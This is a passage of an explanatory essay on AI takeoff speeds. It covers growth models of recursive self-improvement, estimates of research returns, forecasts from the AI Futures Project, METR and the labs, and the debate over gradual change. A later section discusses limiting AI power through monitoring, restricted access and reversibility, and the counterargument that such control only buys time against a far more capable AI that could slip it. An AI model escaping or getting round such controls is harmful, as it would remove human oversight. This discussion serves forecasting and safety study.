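Suppose each cycle doubles capability. If every cycle takes six months, growth is exponential, with a fourfold rise each year. If the first cycle takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles finish within a year, and capability becomes infinite. The same would happen if each cycle added a fixed amount of capability instead of doubling it. Ord finds that a singularity depends almost entirely on how fast the cycles shorten, provided the gains don't shrink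 too quickly.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a week, because some experiment always takes that long. The first five cycles last about 50 weeks and raise capability 32-fold. After that, capability doubles every week. There is no singularity, but a year of weekly doublings would multiply capability by more than four quadrillion if nothing else slowed it.

Capability can also grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each cycle adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The same rule in the continuous equation (r = 2) gives a singularity, but with cycles of fixed length, capability stays finite at every date even though its percentage growth keeps rising. Ord considers this kind of growth much more likely than a singularity because it requires only strong feedback and a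 minimum cycle length.

Early signs of an explosion can be misleading. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential but would never reach a singularity. Many people would still see those first three months as the start of a curve heading for infinity.

A hard takeoff could happen without a singularity, or even growth that keeps speeding up. If automated research ran at a constant ten times the speed of human research, it would produce a decade of progress each year. Ord stresses that this alone could be dangerous.

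### Measuring the returns

Most researchers who try to measure the feedback report λ/β instead of 1 + λ − β, and they also call it r. The ratio is how many times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Both pass 1 when λ equals β.

The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses records from Stockfish, a chess program whose volunteer developers test each proposed change and publish the results. It measures effort by the number of tests, and output by the gain in playing strength, converted into the computing time it saves. The estimate of λ/β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it is a little below the threshold but too close to rule out a value above it.

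Epoch AI's central estimates are above 1 for four other kinds of software, including computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). None of these results is statistically significant, and each rests on a single average growth rate. The ratio for the whole US economy is only about 0.32, so software looks unusually promising for a runaway loop, but it isn't clear that its ratio is high enough.

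Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reached a similar position for three areas of AI, including language models. Their ranges extend from below 1 to above it, and they describe the underlying measures of research effort and progress as very imperfect. The amount of software progress is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress almost tenfold, and most of that progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

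In a 2025 review for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that automated research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns and cause a software-only explosion. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, another Forethought piece from that year, puts the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for making more chips. The loops that seem most likely to keep accelerating therefore need new equipment and factories. The case for a hard takeoff relies on the software loop because software can change fastest, but that loop has the lowest of the three estimates.

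These loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that supply one another with ideas, in an economy that spends some of its extra output on more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, a singularity arrived within six years if AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. No sector has to pass the threshold by itself, because each can raise the returns in the others. The result depends on the input estimates, though, and adding more sectors doesn't remove the uncertainty about software returns.

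Cunningham and colleagues consider how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They assume that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year and that research inputs have also tripled each year. That puts λ/β at about 1, right on the threshold. The loop's strength also depends on how much a more capable AI adds to research.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining scores from many benchmarks. Doubling effective compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For AI research on AI to sustain its own acceleration, a 4.5-point gain would have to roughly double research effort, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

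The current figure seems to be lower. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. They assume the benefit was close to zero in early 2025, so even a fourfold gain, spread over the 16 points since then, comes to about 9% a point. At that rate, 4.5 points would multiply research effort by about 1.5, not 2.

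The paper concludes that AI progress is probably not yet self-accelerating. It also suggests that the effect is growing, citing OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. An average over the past couple of years may be a poor measure of a feedback loop whose strength is changing that fast.

All these estimates measure returns over a limited range, and Ord shows that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from such data unless they already know the shape of the rest of the curve. A ratio above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but the ratio could fall next year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible, and that governments should urgently prepare for one. Preparing seems reasonable even for someone who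 puts the chance well below half.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people have accepted Good's conclusion on far too little evidence. Thorstad is arguing against the strong claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it surpasses humans by orders of magnitude. Such growth would be extraordinary, so Thorstad thinks defenders of the claim need extraordinary evidence.

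One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Rising difficulty prevents a runaway only if it outpaces the supply of researchers, and for chips it didn't. Research effort grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades or so. That is nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold. Ideas for improving chips clearly got harder to find, but a fully automated loop might still have taken off if AI could have supplied the factories and money as well as the ideas. The figure for the whole economy supports Thorstad much better.

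Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computing power has led to roughly linear gains in programs' ratings.

Ord replies that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about the same factor. The same progress is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Switching to a logarithmic scale also can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. This answers the objection as a general argument against an explosion, but not the practical worry that each improvement might help research too little to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this with their 15% test.

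Bottlenecks are harder to overcome. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling, however good AI gets at that process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI speeds up the parts of the work that are easy to check and the remaining parts then limit progress.

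The obvious candidate for a bottleneck is computing power for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work besides final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain that if researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other, adding AI researchers eventually achieves little and the feedback loop stalls. They tried to measure how far one can replace the other, but the results were inconclusive. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. That would help with tasks that are waiting for a person, but less with an experiment that needs all of a company's chips for a month.

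Thorstad's last main objection is that physical resources limit growth. They do, but a limit matters to a takeoff forecast only if it comes early. The strong claim that Thorstad attacks requires sustained acceleration, while a hard takeoff requires only enough improvement to get from human level to superintelligence within a year. That could happen during a growth spurt that later slows down, so Thorstad's case is stronger against an open-ended explosion than against a hard takeoff.

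### Would one project pull ahead?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated sudden takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow far faster. They disagreed mainly about whether one small project could improve its AI so quickly that it overtook everyone else combined.

Hanson thought this very unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people. A capable mind needs an enormous stock of knowledge and skills, and no single insight supplies them. Firms also buy, copy and steal ideas from one another, so a leader's progress tends to help its rivals advance too. No single farm or factory took over the world when farming, and later industry, brought much faster growth than before.

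Yudkowsky replied by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their brains have broadly the same design, and evolution had relatively little time to produce the differences, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Small changes to a mind can evidently have enormous effects. An AI that could redesign itself would also have an advantage over every earlier innovator. Humans have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years with much the same brains, but such an AI could improve its own ability to think.

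Hanson argued that humans became powerful through culture, once they could copy useful habits from one another well enough for the habits to accumulate. A person who grew up alone would accomplish very little. On this view, sharing explains the human advantage over chimpanzees, and it would favour a large, connected economy over a lone project.

Yudkowsky and Hanson could each point to later events as support. In 2017 the Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier champions within days by learning only from games against itself. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design can overtake a long accumulation of human knowledge, while Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task. The development of large language models looks more like what Hanson described, since they learn from an immense body of human writing and several companies have built similar ones. If better data accounts for most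 progress, as Epoch AI suspects, that also favours Hanson. But one general system now does work that once seemed to need hundreds of specialised programs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

Hanson's argument is weakest if the loop runs inside a company. Rivals can copy a product once it is on sale, but they may know little about an AI that only its developer uses. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. But rivals with similar AIs would speed up too, and staff might leave or hackers might steal the model, as happens in *AI 2027*. How far one project gets ahead therefore depends on secrecy, which the growth equation leaves out, as well as on r.

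### More researchers or better ones

In most of these models, A measures efficiency, not intelligence. If A rises a thousandfold, the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each may be no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound. AIs could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more than improving efficiency.

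A vast number of equally clever researchers may speed up research less than the standard models predict. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that these models treat λ as constant however many researchers there are. They imply that enough engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. But the engineers would have to find an improvement, install it, test it and start again, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

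In Trammell's view, the outcome depends on how fast people or AIs get better at dividing up research and combining the results. If that ability keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusion holds. If it lags somewhat, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it lags badly, automation raises the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this. AIs can share code and memories much more easily than people can, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

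Gains in efficiency may also fail to improve general ability. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Algorithms are often easy to test this way too, so AI research on AI could improve those skills quickly while judgement and other hard-to-score abilities improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The acceleration could still spread to other abilities, for example if an AI working on benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

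All these curves must flatten eventually. Ord expects a successful explosion to start at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AIs shorten each cycle. When the cycles can't get any shorter, he expects growth to settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as improvements run out.

The level at which an intelligence explosion flattens matters as much as its speed. It might continue until it neared the limits of what any mind could do, or stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, or the available training data. It could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. The standard equation can't show these limits, because a power law has no ceiling unless someone adds one. Even an accurate estimate of r therefore wouldn't show whether the explosion would end far above human ability or only slightly above it.

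## How long a takeoff is forecast to last

Several forecasters have estimated how long a takeoff would last, despite not knowing the shape of the curve. Their central estimates range from about one to three years, and each forecaster gives at least a 10% chance that it would last a decade or more. The estimates differ partly because the forecasters measure from different starting points.

The recent models draw heavily on one that Tom Davidson published in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his model, takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the mental work in the world economy and ends when it could do all of it. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50% that it would last less than three years and 80% that it would last less than ten.

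AI will probably automate AI research before most other work, so on this definition the automation of AI research is already well under way when the measured period begins. In the same post, Davidson measured from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, and the chance of a takeoff under a year fell to about 10%. The forecast also depended on how difficult AGI is to develop. Davidson's median guess was that training it would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering that to 10^31 raised the chance of a takeoff under a year, on the original definition, from 25% to 40%.

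### Human years divided by machine speed

In *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long each stage of takeoff would take if people did all the research with a fixed stock of chips. They then divided each estimate by how much AI would speed up that research.

They measure the takeoff from the arrival of a superhuman coder, which they assumed would come in March 2027. Using 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including deciding what to study. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any person at research, and a superintelligence is vastly better than any person at every mental task.

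| Stage | Time for human researchers alone | Research speed when the stage begins | Median date it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 times human | July 2027 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times human | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times human | April 2028 |

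The second stage involves research that would take humans 19 years. At a constant 25 times human speed, it would take about nine months. But the AI keeps improving, and its speed climbs towards 250 times human, so the stage takes only about four months. On these central estimates, AI gets through more than a century of human research in 13 months.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier essay from Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected superintelligence after about a year of automated research, but for a different reason. He thought AI could probably compress a decade of human progress in algorithms into less than a year, and that this would be enough to reach superintelligence. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AIs make more than ten times as much progress, at a much faster rate.

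The speeds come from surveys of AI researchers and the forecasters' own reasoning. For example, they guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide which ones were worthwhile.

The one-year figure is much less certain than it looks in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, or from three months to more than 70 years after the superhuman coder. Their range for how long the last stage would take human researchers alone is 2.4 years to a million years. Four outside forecasts, collected by the company FutureSearch, gave a combined estimate of more than six months for the first stage, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure. In December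 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note saying their forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

### A simulation with research taste

That month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this calculation with a simulation. The simulated takeoff starts with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which must also match a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. The takeoff ends with superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the typical professional.

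The simulation lets the company add chips during takeoff. It also separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, from AXRP, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model, because everyone would be waiting for experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a shortage of chips doesn't limit the gains from taste as quickly.

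The fastest takeoffs in the simulation therefore come from a loop in which better software gives AI better taste, which leads to better software. Suppose each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires ten times as much accumulated research as the one before. If the improvement in taste makes research 30 times as productive, the next tenfold gain takes a third as long. If it makes research only three times as productive, the next gain takes more than three times as long, and the explosion fizzles out unless the company gets more chips. This is the same condition as in the growth equation, with taste in place of the number of researchers.

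With Lifland's estimates, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that helps design and make chips or speeds up the wider economy. Kokotajlo considered the model the best available for an intelligence explosion, but trusted it less on how long takeoff would last than on when it would start.

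In an AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten. His median is twice the one-year median from *AI 2027*, partly because he measured from an easier milestone, which would be reached earlier. A hard takeoff starts later than either milestone, at roughly human-level AI, so its probability should be higher than Lifland's 30%.

Subtracting one forecast date from another can also give a misleading estimate of a takeoff's length. At the time of the interview, Lifland's median was about 2032 for the automated coder and about 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Those dates are about three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between the two milestones was about 1.25 years. Both steps have a small chance of taking a very long time, so the median for the total time is longer than the sum of the two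 steps' medians.

The AI Futures Project changed the model again in mid-2026, shortly after publishing *AI 2040*. The earlier version let AIs benefit from a better algorithm at once. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the new version makes them wait for a training run, one of the delays in Ord's account of cycle times. Its forecast takeoffs are somewhat slower, and very fast ones are less likely. A third forecaster, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for this update, worried about similar delays that nobody had thought of, and so gave a 25% chance that such a delay would make takeoff last at least six months.

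The group now forecasts what will happen if companies go as fast as the technology allows, but companies may go slower. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

### How one assumption can move a date by 21 years

To estimate when takeoff will start, forecasters have often extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes successfully half the time. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa argues that the AI Futures Model depends far too heavily on how this trend continues. One of the model's 33 parameters determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it can move the model's forecast for the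 automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose AI can do 16-hour tasks today and the next doubling of task length takes four months. The table gives the time until AI can do tasks that take a person one working year (2,000 hours) or 100 working years.

| Each doubling takes | One year of work | A century of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 months | 30 months |
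| The same time | 28 months | 54 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 38 months | 106 months |

Forecasters don't agree on which column describes an automated coder. A requirement 100 times as demanding adds only nine months if doublings keep getting shorter, but more than five years if they keep getting longer. The real model is more complicated. It measures doublings in effective compute instead of months, and in it the supply of chips grows more slowly in the 2030s, which pushes the late forecasts even later.

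Lifland expects the doublings to get easier. An AI that could complete a hundred-year project would already be good at planning and at noticing its mistakes, so a 500-year project would require few new skills, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. Lifland also argues that an AI better than people at every task would have no maximum task length, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the curve will start to bend, and Lifland set the parameter largely by intuition.

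New data can still shift the forecasts considerably. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, reduced the task length required of an automated coder from three years to one. His median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

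By mid-2026 the group preferred to extrapolate "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 was doubling about every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The result depends heavily on the starting uplift. If the true uplift was only 1.2, near the low end of the evidence Kokotajlo considered, the same calculation gives 33 months. If it was 4, the average Anthropic's staff reported in April, it gives 13 months.

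Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. It starts in January 2026 with AI able to do between a quarter and half of AI research tasks. That share rises with effective compute but never quite reaches 100%. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, even though the model leaves out research taste and cannot produce a singularity.

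Kwa's model forecasts when AI research will be automated, but it doesn't estimate how long takeoff would last after that. Kwa notes that takeoff could be faster than the model suggests if AIs also developed superhuman taste. The date of 99% automation depends mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to take over each further share of the work. The balance between labour and computing power matters much less, because both grow quickly in the model. It would probably matter more in a takeoff of a few months, when AI labour could multiply while the number of chips barely grew.

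Takeoffs that start earlier are also more likely to be fast. Lifland points out that if companies automate coding soon, they will have needed relatively little extra computing power and few new algorithms to do it. The remaining distance to superintelligence is then probably shorter too.

### Measurements from inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

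The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

Anthropic measures something slightly different, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate.

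The speedup from automation grows faster than these shares do. In Kwa's model, automated tasks take almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does 26% of the work, the same staff can get through about 1.35 times as much. At 46% they can get through 1.85 times as much, and at 90% ten times. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the figure, from 50 times to 100. AI's share could therefore rise steadily for a long time with modest results, then bring enormous gains as it approached 100%, if experiments didn't become the limit first.

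The conversion is crude because OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that people chose to give to agents, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, the rough size of the effect agrees with Anthropic's judgement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. One reason is that writing code is only part of the job. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, code reviewers have become the bottleneck.

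Research taste may be a better guide to what happens after coding is automated. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at taste on tasks with checkable answers. If taste is already near human level when coding becomes fully automated, the first stage of takeoff could be very short. But choosing the next step is easier to test than choosing a research direction that proves useful two years later, and AI's ability to choose directions may lag behind.

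These figures don't show whether a runaway loop has begun. To find out, an outsider would need to compare the growth in capability with the growth in the company's chips and research effort over several generations of models. The published shares cover less than a year and mainly measure who does the work.

Outsiders have had trouble getting better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

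Measuring uplift by experiment is getting harder too. The obvious method is to have programmers do some of their tasks without AI, but AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, told Lifland that hardly anyone now wants to give it up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

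In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the number. This makes a software explosion somewhat more plausible, since a company that got most of its gains from algorithms might keep improving its models without ever-larger training runs.

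But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and they made their recent discoveries while the supply of chips was growing fast. Nobody has seen how quickly algorithms improve when a laboratory has far more researchers than before but the same number of chips, the situation Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in their first forecast.

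## Bottlenecks, adoption and the case for gradual change

New AI capabilities reach AI companies first and everyone else later, mostly through products. The best case for gradual continuation rests on that delay, so it doesn't depend on AI research slowing down. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold no matter how fast AI methods could improve, because most of AI's benefits and harms come when people use it.

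### From a new model to a changed economy

They divide the path into four stages, and Narayanan gave an example of each in a World Bank talk. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In adaptation, people and organisations rearrange themselves around the technology, and his example was "extreme personalization".

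Researchers slow invention by crowding around the same ideas, as when the AI field neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be gradual mainly because of what happens after invention.

Products take longest to develop where mistakes do the most damage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving lets them onto harder roads, which supply better data. That loop has taken more than two decades because developers can't let cars learn by crashing repeatedly.

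Tests can also make a product look ready when it isn't. A tool for predicting sepsis, built by the software company Epic, seemed accurate until hospitals used it and it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the data contained part of the answer.

Even when a product works, people still have to change their habits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that others confuse deployment (making a product available) with diffusion (people actually using it). A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT introduced "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

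Many people can adopt a technology and still use it for little of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The same study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI. Even if AI had doubled their output in those hours, the gain for the whole economy would have been at most 3.5%.

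Reorganisation is usually the slowest stage. According to the economic historian Paul David, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising people. Some institutions take even longer. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

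The stages also depend on one another. Developers learn what a product needs from the people who use it, and much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down. This learning may therefore have to happen again in each industry, or even each firm.

This is good evidence about electricity, computers and the internet, but weaker evidence about AI, because AI could help to redesign the factories that adopt it, which electric motors could not do.

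### Bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a project takes ten years, and AI makes 90% of the work 100 times as fast. Nine years of work shrink to about a month, but the remaining year is unchanged. The project now takes about 13 months, so it runs only about nine times as fast.

In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

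Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does 90% of a project's work a hundred times as fast, speeding up that 90% further has almost no effect. Extending AI to another 9% of the work makes the whole project more than five times as fast again. A more capable AI therefore matters mainly if it can do tasks the earlier one couldn't.

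The share that AI speeds up may also be smaller than it looks. If a builder spends two weeks writing a planning application and then waits a year for a decision, an AI that writes it in a minute saves less than 4% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor often find that earlier software has already sped up much of the work that AI tackles, while regulation or another outside constraint keeps the real bottleneck in place. In law, part of the gain may disappear as both sides produce more documents.

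People who expect a fast takeoff can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that the bottleneck will last. In the ten-year project, the part AI can't speed up used to take 10% of the time and now takes 92%, so everyone has a strong reason to shorten it. Halving it would cut the project to about seven months. The formula also holds only if the project stays the same, and a good enough simulation might let engineers skip a round of physical tests. But AI can't make a cell divide faster or observe a drug's ten-year effects in one year.

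### Capability and power

An extremely capable AI could still need people to give it access, money or approval. Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of superintelligence focus too much on intelligence and too little on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Humans today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so on this view it adds to human power as long as people control what it can access.

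Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The danger is that greater capability leads to greater power, and then to a loss of human control. They would prevent this by limiting how much power capable AI acquires, rather than by relying on alignment. Besides the monitoring described earlier, they suggest giving each system only the access its task requires and making its actions reversible. Narayanan was still making a similar argument in October 2026, in an episode of The Ezra Klein Show called *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

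Competition could undermine such restrictions if the firms that hand the most control to AI do best. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by citing the history of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which was known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. But car crashes are easy to see, and regulators can take the cars off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media did not follow this pattern.

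Scott Alexander and other members of Kokotajlo's forecasting group replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think control is useful while AI is close to human level, mainly as a way to gain time. They compare using it against a much more capable AI to relying on good passwords when a foreign intelligence service wants your secrets. Even with excellent computer security, a spy agency still worries about whether its staff are loyal.

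This dispute depends partly on how much people contribute when they work with AI. In chess they contribute almost nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a human player can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect few important tasks to be like chess. In forecasting, for example, they think much of the error comes from chance, so extra computation helps little. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the current human level, and says people have become much better at forecasting in the past few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point, because people with better tools can keep improving too. That is true, but if the tool does nearly all the work, the person may control the result only formally.

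### Routes to superintelligence and what could block them

Bottlenecks could also slow invention itself. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), examines how AI might advance from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the report, AGI matches a median person at most mental tasks, while ASI reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner.

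The report describes four routes, which could all operate at once. The most familiar is scaling up computing power, data and model size. Even if no single AI became cleverer than a person, millions of fast copies might together count as superintelligent. Another route is a paradigm change, such as a completely new architecture, which is nearly impossible to forecast.

Superintelligence could also emerge from groups of AGIs that form companies or trade in markets. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. However, people in organisations gain a lot from having different skills, and it isn't clear that copies of one model would gain as much.

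The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues take to include more than better code and chip designs. AIs can also produce proofs, tools and training data that later AIs build on, much as people inherit a culture. They can specialise and reinvest the resources this saves. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he'd had to hunt and farm.

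They list seven frictions that could slow these routes, each with something that might counteract it.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies need good training data faster than people produce it | Simulations, self-play, and answers that models improve by thinking for longer |
| Money and natural resources | Investment, chips, energy and data-centre sites can't keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, and greater efficiency |
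| Neural networks | Extensions of today's methods never reach AGI | New methods, which weaker AIs may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | More AI researchers, and better choices of experiment |
| Abstraction barrier | Models recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw data | Large groups of AIs, or learning by interacting with the world |
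| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability quickly enough once it exceeds human level | AIs that write and mark the tests, if people can trust them |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead governments to restrict progress | Commercial pressure and rivalry between countries |

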